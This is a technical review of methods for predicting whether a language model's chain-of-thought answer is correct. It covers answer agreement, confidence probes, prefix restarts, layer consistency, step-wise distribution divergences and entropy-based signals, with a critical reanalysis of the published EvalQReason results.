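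Step-by-step reasoning seems to make wrong answers coincide more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off, so that the weights stay the same. Each model answered every problem eight times. If n of the answers to a problem are wrong, and n(a) of them give the particular wrong answer a, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

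C = Σ n(a)(n(a) − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If five answers are wrong and four are the same, C is 12/20, or 0.6. On MATH-500, turning on reasoning raised the average C from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32B model. C rose in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks). Reasoning reduces errors, and the remaining ones may come from different problems, so Althoubi repeated the test on problems where both modes produced at least two wrong answers. C still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

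This did not make voting less useful overall. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average, so there were fewer problems on which the vote could pick a wrong answer. On MATH-500, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors with reasoning on or off. Unanimity is still evidence for an answer, but when a reasoning model makes a mistake, disagreement among its answers is less likely to reveal it.

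### Comparing the chains as well as the answers

A majority vote uses only the final answer of each chain. In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, Xu, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rest of the text could be used to predict when the majority answer is wrong. Their benchmark, R2PE, has about 38,300 questions, each with five chains from one of several models. The questions come from eight datasets covering mathematics, common sense, physics, fact verification and open-domain question answering.

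Their baseline, the answer discernibility score (ADS), is the number of chains that give the majority answer. The baseline flags an answer as wrong if its ADS is below 2.5, or below 4.5 for yes/no and multiple-choice questions, where chains are more likely to agree by chance.

The process discernibility score (PDS) also compares the chains sentence by sentence. For each sentence in one chain, a language-inference model finds the sentence in another chain that best supports it, and scores the match as the probability that the second sentence implies the first minus the probability that it contradicts it. The lowest-scoring sentence sets the score for the pair, so a single contradiction is enough to make it negative. The average over all ordered pairs is the process supervision score (PSS), which lies between −1 and 1. With n chains,

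PDS = ½ [ 2(ADS − n/2)/n + PSS ],

and a PDS below 0 (or 0.4 for yes/no and multiple-choice questions) marks the answer as wrong.

One question from the multi-hop dataset HotpotQA asks for the nationality of the actor who played a Russian hostage taker in "Hostage for a Day". Four of GPT-4's chains answered "American", and one gave the correct answer, "Canadian". The ADS is 4, so the baseline accepts "American". But the chains contradicted each other about who the actor was, and the PDS was negative. The vote term is 0.6 for four votes out of five, so the PSS must have been below −0.6.

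When all five votes agree, the vote term is 1, and no PSS can bring the PDS below 0. The method therefore can never flag a unanimous error on questions with free-form answers at the published threshold.

In the table, AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Wrong answers are the positive class. All values are averages over models, in percent or percentage points.

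| Dataset | Gain in F1 from PDS | AUC-PR of ADS | AUC-PR of PDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 4.2 | 57.5 | 61.2 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 3.5 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 4.5 | 52.9 | 56.3 |
| Play (common sense) | 2.3 | 52.1 | 53.0 |
| Physics | 6.6 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| FEVER (fact verification) | 3.7 | 55.3 | 57.0 |
| HotpotQA (open-domain) | 7.0 | 83.6 | 86.6 |
| 2WikiMultihop (open-domain) | 9.8 | 69.2 | 72.0 |

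The text of the chains evidently helps, but the F1 gains overstate how much. On the two open-domain sets, F1 rose by 7.0 and 9.8 points, but AUC-PR rose by only about 3. Much of the F1 gain on these sets probably comes from the threshold, because a cut-off of 2.5 votes accepts most wrong majority answers, while the PDS flags more answers.

Flagging more answers also produces more false alarms. On GPT-4's HotpotQA answers, the PDS caught 68 wrong answers that had passed the vote count, and wrongly rejected 53 right ones. Xu and colleagues examined those 53. In 18, the inference model had wrongly detected a conflict. In 14, the chains did conflict although the answer was right. In another 14, some chains contained extra information, and in 7 the chains solved the problem in different ways. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends reporting both kinds of outcome for any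 method that replaces a majority answer, because net accuracy doesn't show how many right answers the method makes wrong.

### Answers forced out partway

Sampling five or forty chains takes a lot of compute, and a single chain can contain evidence of how settled its answer is. *Chain-of-Probe* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) looks for this evidence on multiple-choice questions. Before the reasoning starts and after each sentence, the method adds "So, the answer is (" and records the probability of each option letter. It then removes the added words, and the model continues its chain.

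In 43% to 52% of chains from four older models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the leading answer option stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end. These chains were right much more often than those in which the leading option changed (about 86% versus 39% for LLaMA-2-70B). Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this gap to easier questions, which a model can answer without reasoning. When reasoning changed the answer, it more often turned a wrong answer into a right one than the reverse.

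To choose among several chains for one question, they combine the level and the growth of confidence. If p(i) is the probability of the chain's final answer after sentence i of k,

CoP score = (1/(k + 1)) Σ p(i) + (p(k) − p(0))/k.

A two-sentence chain with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.57 + 0.30 = 0.87. A chain that stays at 0.9 throughout scores 0.90, so the growth term does not quite make up for the lower early probabilities.

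Across questions, higher scores went with higher accuracy. But differences in difficulty between questions can't help the score pick the best of five chains for the same question. On that task, using the score raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points over majority voting, on average across seven models and four test sets. On MMLU, three of the seven models did slightly worse than with voting.

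Changes in confidence were more useful for finding bad reasoning behind right answers. In GPT-4's grading, about 20% of right answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had an error in the chain. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained a decision tree on the highest and lowest confidence and the largest drop between sentences. When they resampled until the tree accepted a chain, 75.5% of the final chains were fully correct, compared with 62.0% of those written without sampling. However, a confidence curve can't reveal an error if confidence stays high throughout. Of the 109 faulty LLaMA-2-7B chains that the tree accepted, 89.9% had the same top answer from start to finish.

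STEP, the method of Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, uses almost the same probe. After each line of a multiple-choice chain, it adds "Final Answer:" and converts the model's scores for the option letters into probabilities that sum to 1. With q(i) for the probability of the eventually submitted answer after step i of T, its simplest score is the average of q(i). A second score uses the gap between the two most probable options. The recommended one is a weighted average,

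score = Σ w(i) q(i) / Σ w(i), with w(i) = exp(β i/T).

A positive β favours later steps. With β = 5 and four steps, the last step gets 72% of the weight and the first gets less than 2%. Yu and colleagues justify this by pointing out that early steps often just restate the question, before the model has committed to any option, and that the gap in q(i) between right and wrong chains widens later on. (Freja and colleagues compare whole token distributions instead of option letters.)

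The tests covered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on four benchmarks. The table compares STEP's AUROC with that of the best of three output-only baselines: entropy, perplexity and the highest token probability, each computed over all generated text.

| Benchmark | Qwen: output only | Qwen: plain average | Qwen: weighted | Llama: output only | Llama: plain average | Llama: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
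| MMLU | 0.540 | 0.752 | 0.759 | 0.498 | 0.821 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.570 | 0.761 | 0.769 | 0.491 | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| Belebele (reading) | 0.554 | 0.836 | 0.842 | 0.538 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.588 | 0.780 | 0.784 | 0.487 | 0.888 | 0.892 |

The gains over the baselines are large, but the baselines are weak because they mostly measure how predictable the wording was. Just counting the steps at which the submitted answer was the model's top choice scored 0.65 to 0.79 for Qwen and 0.77 to 0.87 for Llama. Using probabilities raised these scores by 0.03 to 0.13, and giving later steps more weight added less than 0.01.

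It is unclear whether the course of the chain matters much. On Llama, the AUROC rose with β until about 5 to 10, then levelled off. At β = 10, the last step of a four-step chain has 92% of the weight, so the probability of the answer after the whole chain might do nearly as well alone. Yu and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also used only one chain per question, so the AUROC may partly reflect which questions were easy, as in the broad comparisons from Chain-of-Probe.

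### Restarting a chain

A model forced to answer partway through its reasoning may give a different answer from the one it would reach by continuing. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the potential of a partial chain as the probability that the model ends with the right answer if it continues from that point. They estimated it from 128 continuations, so if 32 of them end correctly, the estimate is 0.25. A stretch of reasoning helps if it raises the potential and hurts if it lowers it.

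Unlike the agreement signals, potential requires the reference answer, so it can't be used to check the answer to a new question. But it helps explain what restarting a chain measures. The share of restarts that reproduce the chain's answer estimates its potential at the cut if that answer is correct, or the probability of repeating the mistake if it is wrong.

Bachmann and colleagues prove that the potential never falls on average over correct chains, but it was much more erratic in individual chains. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it rose more or less steadily in only 15% to 45% of correct chains, depending on the model. In many chains it rose sharply at a key idea, and in some it fell sharply when the model pursued a dead end. In 14% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct chains, it stayed near zero until almost the end, which the researchers attribute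 to lucky guesses. The share was 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and zero for Qwen3-32B. The potential also does not always follow what a human would call progress. In one chain, the smaller Qwen2.5 model completed most of the difficult work with little effect on the potential, and the easy calculation that remained was the main obstacle.

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) used restarts to score answers without a reference answer. They cut each chain after 75% of its tokens and had the model finish it again. If the two answers match, that answer scores 1; otherwise, each scores ½. They tested five reasoning models on four sets of science and mathematics problems. In all 20 combinations of model and problem set, the models reproduced right answers more often than wrong ones on average.

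The results for GPT-OSS-120B are below. The last three columns give the AUROC among chains for the same problem. "End confidence" is the token confidence measure from Fu and colleagues, taken near the end of the chain, and P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

| Problem set | Right answers reproduced | Wrong answers reproduced | Prefix consistency | End confidence | P(True) |
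|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 87.8% | 48.1% | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Brumo 2025 | 83.8% | 56.7% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Prefix consistency was the best signal in 15 of the 20 combinations, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.80. A chain's own answer can score only 1 or ½, so the signal's AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two reproduction rates. For FrontierScience-Olympiad, that is 0.5 + 0.437/2, or 0.72.

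On AIME 2025, the model repeated more than three in five of its wrong answers. A likely reason is that the restart keeps the first three quarters of the chain, including any mistakes there. A right answer can also fail the test if it comes from a lucky guess after the cut, because the chain's potential at 75% is then low and a restart will usually miss the answer. This makes the test worse at finding right answers but better at finding sound chains.

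Iwase and colleagues also used the scores as vote weights. Suppose there are only two possible answers, single chains are right with probability π, and the models reproduce right and wrong answers at rates r(C) and r(W). When a restart changes the answer, both answers get the same weight and cancel out. With enough chains, the right answer therefore wins if π r(C) is greater than (1 − π) r(W), which means

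π > r(W) / (r(C) + r(W)).

At the rates for FrontierScience-Olympiad, the right answer would win a weighted vote whenever more than 25% of chains are right, compared with 50% for ordinary voting. Real gains are smaller, partly because right answers are less reproducible on hard problems. Weighted voting came close to ordinary voting's best accuracy with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. It raised Ministral3-14B's accuracy on Brumo 2025 from about 69% to 74% at the same large token budget. It did not improve Nemotron3-30B's accuracy on AIME 2025, where ordinary voting already got 97% right.

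### Agreement between layers

Agreement can also be measured inside the model, without any extra text. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and normally only the last layer's output determines the next token. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, applied the same final conversion to earlier layers, which gives each layer an answer of its own. Their signal is the share of the L − 1 earlier layers whose answer matches the last layer's,

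IC = (1/(L − 1)) Σ 1[answer of layer l = answer of layer L].

Each layer had to be corrected for bias first. On one logic dataset, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability of over 90% whatever the question.

In one puzzle from that dataset, a chain that followed the given rules had an internal consistency of 0.875, and one that relied on an invented rule had 0.656. Across Llama-2 and Mistral models, chains with wrong answers generally had lower internal consistency. Xie and colleagues also weighted each chain's vote by its internal consistency, using 40 chains per question. They report improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 points, but those figures match the gain over a single chain generated without sampling. The gain over ordinary voting on the same standard chains was 0.6 to 1.7 points. All the questions had true-or-false answers, so even a layer with random answers would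 agree with the last layer half the time.

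## Does change between adjacent steps tell more than convergence on the final step?

Xie and colleagues compared a model's layers at one point in the text. Freja and colleagues make a similar comparison between steps in the chain. Their framework, EvalQReason, tests whether the distance between adjacent steps (a local signal) or the distance to the last step (a global signal) better predicts a correct final answer.

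### One distribution per step

A step may have five tokens or a hundred, and the model computes a distribution for each, so Freja and colleagues first reduce every step to a single distribution. For a step of T tokens, they average the probabilities that each vocabulary item x received,

P(x) = (1/T) Σ p(t, x),

where p(t, x) is the probability of x at the t-th token. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, and a two-token step had the distributions (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), its average would be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

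The average distribution can suggest uncertainty even when the model was certain at every token. If the model is sure of the first vocabulary item at one token and sure of the second at the next, the distributions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) average to (0.5, 0.5, 0). The entropy of that average is 0.69, the same as if the model had given the two items equal probability at both tokens. Freja and colleagues interpret a rise in this entropy from one step to the next as a loss of confidence, but it can also mean that the second step uses more varied words.

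When a model is nearly sure of most tokens in a step, each token's average probability is close to its share of the step. If the equals sign makes up four of the 40 tokens, its average probability is about 0.1. Averaging discards the order of the tokens, so "x = 3, y = 5" and "x = 5, y = 3" have almost the same averages. One wrong digit in a 40-token step shifts at most 2.5% of the probability.

*JuDi* (2026) describes a related loss in speculative decoding, where one model drafts text and a larger one decides what to keep. Accepting or rejecting whole steps by their mean divergence lowered accuracy by about 2% to 5% compared with deciding token by token, partly because many unimportant tokens outweighed the few that mattered.

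### Two ways to compare steps

Consecutive Step Divergence (CSD) compares each step with the next, and Step-to-Final Convergence (SFC) compares each step with the last. For a chain of n steps, and some measure D of the difference between two distributions,

CSD(i) = D(P(i), P(i+1)) and SFC(i) = D(P(i), P(n)), for i from 1 to n − 1.

Freja and colleagues use five versions of D. The main one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

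KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is zero for identical distributions and large when P gives high probability to tokens that are very improbable under Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint, so it is the same in both directions. The Hellinger distance is √(½ Σ(√P(x) − √Q(x))²). Cosine similarity treats the distributions as vectors and measures the angle between them, with 1 for identical directions. The last measure is the difference in entropy, which keeps its sign in CSD but not in SFC.

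Suppose a chain has three steps with the averages (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The KL divergence of the first step from the second is

0.7 log(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) = 0.03.

| Measure | Steps 1 and 2 (CSD) | Steps 2 and 3 (CSD and SFC) | Steps 1 and 3 (SFC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
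| Hellinger distance | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Entropy difference | +0.10 | −0.10 (SFC: 0.10) | 0 |

With KL divergence, CSD is 0.03 between steps 1 and 2 and 1.00 between steps 2 and 3, so most of the change happens between the second and third steps. SFC is 1.17 for step 1 and 1.00 for step 2, so neither step was much like the last. The entropy difference between steps 1 and 3 is zero, although the most probable token has changed, because entropy does not depend on which token has which probability.

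The last values of CSD and SFC are always the same, apart from the sign of the entropy difference, because both compare the last two steps. In a three-step chain they share half their values, and in a two-step chain they are the same signal.

Freja and colleagues interpret low CSD as coherence and high CSD as drift or contradiction, although a chain that repeats one sentence has a CSD near zero and a sound solution that moves from algebra to geometry has a high one. The size of the values suggests that CSD mostly measures shared vocabulary. On the easier AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B's correct chains had KL values of about 4 to 6, and its incorrect chains about 6 to 10. Freja and colleagues add 0.0000001 to every probability to avoid dividing by zero. A token that makes up 2% of one step and is practically absent from the next therefore adds at most about 0.24 to the KL value, so reaching a value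 of 5 would take around 20 such tokens, or 40% of the step.

SFC has a different weakness. Its reference point is the model's own last step, which may be wrong, although Freja and colleagues describe SFC as alignment with the final answer. On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, SFC fell steadily along nearly parallel curves for MathStral-7B's correct and incorrect chains.

### The chains and the classifiers

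Freja and colleagues used problems from AIME and Math-500 and multiple-choice medical board exam questions from MedQA. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics model MathStral-7B and the medical model Qwen-Medicine-7B. They generated one chain per question with each model, always selecting the most probable token. If a chain had no final answer within 512 tokens, they reran the question with a limit of 1,024 and then 2,048.

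They kept 240 of 935 AIME problems, 80 from each third of the examination, because only about a quarter of MathStral's answers were right. This balanced the difficulty of the problems, but the share of right answers stayed at about a quarter.

| Questions | Model | Correct chains | Incorrect chains | F1 if all are accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | MathStral | 207 | 270 | 0.61 |
| Math-500 | Qwen | 239 | 256 | 0.65 |
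| AIME | MathStral | 62 | 178 | 0.41 |
| AIME | Qwen | 33 | 201 | 0.25 |
| MedQA | Qwen | 592 | 651 | 0.65 |
| MedQA | Qwen-Medicine | 536 | 721 | 0.60 |

(The last row adds up to 1,257 chains, although the set has 1,243 questions.)

Freja and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.2, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. They describe their stored scores as raw, but the Hugging Face library setting they name normally returns scores after the penalty has been applied. If that happened here, the distributions would change along the chain simply because more tokens had already appeared. The effect could be large in mathematics, where a solution has to repeat its numbers and symbols.

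CSD and SFC each produce a series of values, so Freja and colleagues trained six classifiers to turn the series into a verdict. Three were classical: logistic regression, a support vector machine and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. These received about 20 summary features per chain, such as the mean of each measure, its slope, its largest jump and its last value. The last value of the three divergences and of cosine similarity is identical in CSD and SFC. The other three classifiers were neural networks (a plain network, a GRU and an LSTM) that received all five measures for every step, in order. GRUs and LSTMs carry information from one step to the next.

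### Which measure did better?

The table gives F1 and then AUROC for the classifier with the highest F1 in each case, with ties going to the higher AUROC.

| Questions, model | Classical, CSD | Classical, SFC | Network, CSD | Network, SFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500, MathStral | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.75 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.78, 0.83 |
| Math-500, Qwen | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.87 |
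| AIME, MathStral | 0.57, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.58 | 0.77, 0.88 | 0.86, 0.94 |
| AIME, Qwen | 0.57, 0.82 | 0.40, 0.69 | 0.86, 0.97 | 0.80, 0.79 |
| MedQA, Qwen | 0.59, 0.59 | 0.62, 0.58 | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.67, 0.66 |
| MedQA, Qwen-Medicine | 0.59, 0.60 | 0.59, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.64, 0.66 |

Freja and colleagues write that CSD consistently outperforms SFC. With classical classifiers, this is roughly true of F1, where CSD scored higher in 10 of 18 comparisons (three classifiers on six sets of chains), SFC scored higher in 6, and 2 were ties. On AUROC, each scored higher in 8. The abstract reports an F1 of 0.78 for CSD with classical classifiers, but that is SFC's score, and CSD's best was 0.77.

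With neural networks, CSD did better than SFC in 14 of 18 comparisons by F1 and in 11 by AUROC. These comparisons are far from independent, since each set of chains appears three times. Counting only the best network for each set, CSD and SFC each win three by F1. SFC's largest lead is on AIME with MathStral, where it had an F1 of 0.86 and an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.77 and 0.88 for CSD.

Both signals are weak on MedQA. The classical classifiers scored no higher on F1 than accepting every chain would, and the networks scored only slightly higher.

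### How few chains decide the contest

The F1 of 0.88 and the AUROC of 0.97 in the abstract's main claim come from different experiments. The F1 is for MathStral on Math-500, and the AUROC is for Qwen on AIME, where most of the 33 correct chains went into training.

Freja and colleagues do not give the sizes of their test sets, but the F1, accuracy and balanced accuracy together nearly determine them. The result with an AUROC of 0.97 has an F1 of 0.86, an accuracy of 0.96 and a balanced accuracy of 0.98, which fit a test set of 24 chains, 3 of them correct. The table shows the counts that fit the published scores on AIME.

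| Model and classifier | Signal | Correct chains accepted | Incorrect chains accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathStral, best network | CSD | 5 of 6 | 2 of 18 | 0.77 |
| MathStral, best network | SFC | 6 of 6 | 2 of 18 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, best network | CSD | 3 of 3 | 1 of 21 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, best network | SFC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 21 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, best classical | CSD | 2 of 5 | 0 of 31 | 0.57 |
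| Qwen, best classical | SFC | 2 of 5 | 3 of 31 | 0.40 |

If these counts are right, SFC beat CSD on MathStral's chains by one chain. On Qwen's chains, each network made one mistake, and CSD got the higher F1 because its mistake lowered the score less. CSD's largest advantage with the classical classifiers, 17 points of F1, comes from three incorrect chains. An AUROC based on three correct chains is also very unstable, because each chain accounts for a third of it.

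The F1 of 0.88 is better supported, as it is consistent with 42 correct verdicts on 48 chains. But the SFC scores for the same model and problems are consistent with 72 chains, so the two signals were apparently tested on different selections. The claim that networks beat classical classifiers by 29 points on Qwen's AIME chains has the same problem, since the two scores are consistent with test sets of 24 and 36 chains.

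### Labels, rival methods and length

Freja and colleagues list EvalQReason as unsupervised and say it needs no training labels. This is true of CSD and SFC, which need only the model's distributions. But every score above comes from a classifier trained on chains labelled as correct or incorrect, and anyone using the method needs such labels too. The method doesn't need labels for individual steps, which cost much more.

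They also compare their F1 of 88.0% with published scores for other methods, the best of which is 79.6% for ReasonEval, a trained step checker, but the tasks differ. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) tested ReasonEval and the older ROSCOE on 159 solutions that all had the right final answer, though 83 contained an invalid step. A perfect predictor of final answers would accept all 159 and score about 32% on their measure, which averages the F1 for sound solutions and the F1 for flawed ones. Two other scores in the comparison come from Zheng and colleagues, who asked models to find the earliest wrong step, and whose "F1" is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions. The comparison leaves out the best result Zheng and colleagues report on the same problems, 88.9% for OpenAI's o1-mini.

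A more serious problem is that accuracy in mathematics falls with the number of steps. On Math-500, Qwen got 59.8% right when it used up to six steps, 41.1% with seven to ten, and 31.1% with more than ten. MathStral's accuracy on AIME fell from 34.7% for short chains to 13.6% for long ones. Freja and colleagues attribute the decline to instability in long chains, which also have more erratic CSD values. But harder problems usually need more steps and produce more wrong answers, whether or not the reasoning becomes unstable.

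The classifiers could exploit this. A chain with more steps has more chances of a large jump, and the networks receive one set of values per step, so the number of steps is part of their input. Freja and colleagues report no classifier that uses the number of steps alone. Althoubi got AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500 from output length alone, across eight models, which is as good as the best CSD result on that set. As in the tests of STEP, there is also only one chain per question, so a signal of difficulty would do well. (Even with several chains per question, Zhou and colleagues found that about 99% of the pairs in an AUROC over all questions came from different questions.)

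Length could explain the MedQA results too. Freja and colleagues infer that medical reasoning differs from mathematical reasoning in ways that show up less in the distributions of steps. But long chains were not less accurate on MedQA, where Qwen got 51.1% right with short chains, 45.6% with medium ones and 58.2% with long ones. If CSD and SFC mostly reflect length and difficulty, they should fail where length stops predicting accuracy. The chains are also short, many with three to five steps, and the model is prompted to rule out the wrong options one by one, so the vocabulary may change at each step however good the reasoning is.

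The findings that hold up are fairly modest. On Math-500, classifiers trained on either signal separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.90, though this was across questions and without controlling for length. On MedQA, the AUROCs were only 0.55 to 0.68. The evidence is too thin to rank CSD above SFC. It also doesn't show that a spike in CSD marks a faulty step, because Freja and colleagues had no step labels and tested the signals only against the correctness of the final answer.

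### The same contest with other measurements

Measuring the model's uncertainty about the answer avoids the problem of averaging over words. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, stopped a chain after each step, had the model complete it five times, and computed the entropy of the five answers. The local signal is whether this entropy ever rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. The global signal is the total drop in entropy from the first step to the last.

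On 300 GSM8K problems with Qwen2.5-7B, 68.8% of the chains whose entropy never rose from one step to the next were right, compared with 46.8% of the others. The total drop in entropy had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06). It was slightly larger in wrong chains, some of which settled quickly on a wrong answer. The local signal also predicted correctness on MATH-500, where 63.7% of chains without a rise were right, compared with 30.4% of the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction with seven changes to the original protocol, confirmed the local signal for three models on two full test sets.

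This is better evidence for a local signal than the comparison between CSD and SFC, but the signal is weak for single chains. The counts for the 300 problems imply an AUROC of only about 0.59. Question difficulty may again explain part of the signal. On an easy question, all five answers can agree from the first step onward, which keeps the entropy at zero. Such a chain passes the local test but has a total drop of zero, which would help the local signal and hurt the total drop as predictors of correctness. Zhao found that the local signal still predicted correctness after controlling for chain length, question length and the agreement among three separate samples. But ranking chains from shortest to longest gave about the same overall trade-off between how many answers are accepted and how many of those are right.

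In hidden states, local and global signals predict correctness about equally well. In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) cut the chains of three reasoning models, each with about 14 billion parameters, into 500-token segments and averaged the hidden states within each segment. Their local signal adds up the distances between adjacent segments. Their global signal measures how closely each of these moves follows the direction of the overall change from the first segment to the last. Neither needs a trained classifier. On graduate-level science questions, AIME 2025 and route-planning problems, the mean AUROC was 0.74 for the local signal, with less movement taken as a sign of correctness, and 0.73 for the global one. The local signal did better in seven of the nine model-dataset pairs, mostly by small margins. Because the local signal is a sum, it also tends to grow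 with the length of the chain.

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a case where more movement between steps accompanied correct reasoning. They measured the distances between last-layer hidden states at the ends of adjacent steps as Llama 3.1 8B solved GSM8K problems.

| Move | Correct chains | Incorrect chains |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
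| Second-to-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to the answer | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Changes between early steps were unrelated to correctness, but near the end, hidden states moved further between steps in correct chains. Sun and colleagues then trained classifiers on the hidden states. With the state just before the answer, the average AUROC across layers was 0.81, and adding the last change between steps raised it to 0.83. The change between the first two steps gave 0.63, about as much as the number of steps alone (0.65). So most of the classifiers' performance came from the state just before the answer, and the local change added little.

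Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, measured change from one token to the next. At each token they add the entropy of the model's distribution to its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the previous one, and they score a chain by the highest sum. With small Llama and Qwen models on GSM8K, this gave AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.74 without training. Entropy probably matters a good deal here, because the divergence reaches its maximum (log 2, or 0.69) even when a model is certain of two different tokens in a row. The position of the peak also mattered. Models often recovered from an early peak and reached the right answer, while a late peak of similar height more often came before a wrong one.

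## Should a model's uncertainty be spread evenly over the chain?

The uniform information density (UID) hypothesis from psycholinguistics proposes that speakers spread information as evenly as they can over an utterance, because listeners can process only so much at a time. Information here means surprisal, so less predictable words carry more information. For example, English speakers can keep or drop the "that" in "the friend that I met", and keeping it spreads the surprisal of a new clause over one more word.

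Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether correct chains of thought are even in the same way. They begin with a formula for the listener's effort. If the words have surprisals s(1) to s(N),

effort ∝ Σ s(n)^k + cN, with k > 1 and c > 0.

Suppose k = 2. Two words with a surprisal of 2 each add 8 to the sum, while words with surprisals of 4 and 0 add 16, although the total information is the same. Without the exponent, evenness would not affect the sum, and the formula in the shorter workshop paper by Gwak and colleagues omits it.

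The formula concerns a listener's effort, so it gives no direct reason to expect chains with evenly spread uncertainty to be right more often. Gwak and colleagues conclude that in good chains, the model's uncertainty changes smoothly from one step to the next but differs a lot between parts of the chain.

### Variance and spikes

Their measure of a step's information is the average entropy of its tokens. Unlike the entropy of the averaged distributions that Freja and colleagues use, it doesn't rise merely because a step uses varied words. They then rescale the step entropies E(i) so that the lowest in the chain becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

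u(i) = (E(i) − min E) / (max E − min E).

The global measure is the variance of the u(i), and a high variance means an uneven chain. The local measure counts the changes u(i) − u(i−1) that lie more than three standard deviations from the chain's average change. A low count means a smooth chain.

| Rescaled step entropies | Variance | Spikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
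| 100 steps, all 0 except one in the middle at 1 | 0.01 | 2 |

Gwak and colleagues interpret high variance as a sign of orderly phases, with exploration first and commitment later. The steady fall in the first row fits that description, but the alternating profile has no phases, and its variance of 0.25 is the highest possible for values between 0 and 1.

The alternating profile also counts as perfectly smooth. Its changes are −1 and +1, with a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98, so a spike would have to be a change above 2.74 or below −3.14, which is impossible for rescaled entropies. Because the threshold depends on the chain's own changes, a chain that is jagged throughout has no spikes. A chain of fewer than 12 steps can't have one either, because it has at most 10 changes, and none of n values can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their mean, which is at most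 3 when n is 10 or less.

In the third profile, all the uncertainty is in one step, yet the variance is so low that the chain counts as globally even. This happens because rescaling squeezes the values for all the ordinary steps together at the bottom of the range. The two measures are therefore less independent than their names suggest, since one extreme step can both lower the variance and raise the spike count, and both changes make the chain look worse.

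### Entropy along the chain

The idea of phases comes from average curves. Gwak and colleagues found that, on AIME 2025, the entropy of correct chains fluctuated at first, then settled and fell towards zero, while the entropy of incorrect chains stayed flat and noisy. *ERR+* (2026) reports a similar contrast for several reasoning models, in which only correct chains showed a sustained decline after an exploratory start.

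These are averages, and a single step's entropy seems to carry almost no information about whether the step is right. In *InfoDensity*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed step entropies for the annotated solutions in ProcessBench and tested whether entropy drops more at a correct step than at a first wrong one. Across five models and four problem sets, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53, close to chance.

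The curves for whole solutions, however, ended at lower entropy for correct solutions than for incorrect ones in every combination of model and problem set, although the decline was weaker for two Qwen3 models on MATH and Omni-MATH. Question difficulty may again explain part of that difference. Also, other models had written most of the solutions, so the entropies mostly measure a model's uncertainty in predicting text it did not write.

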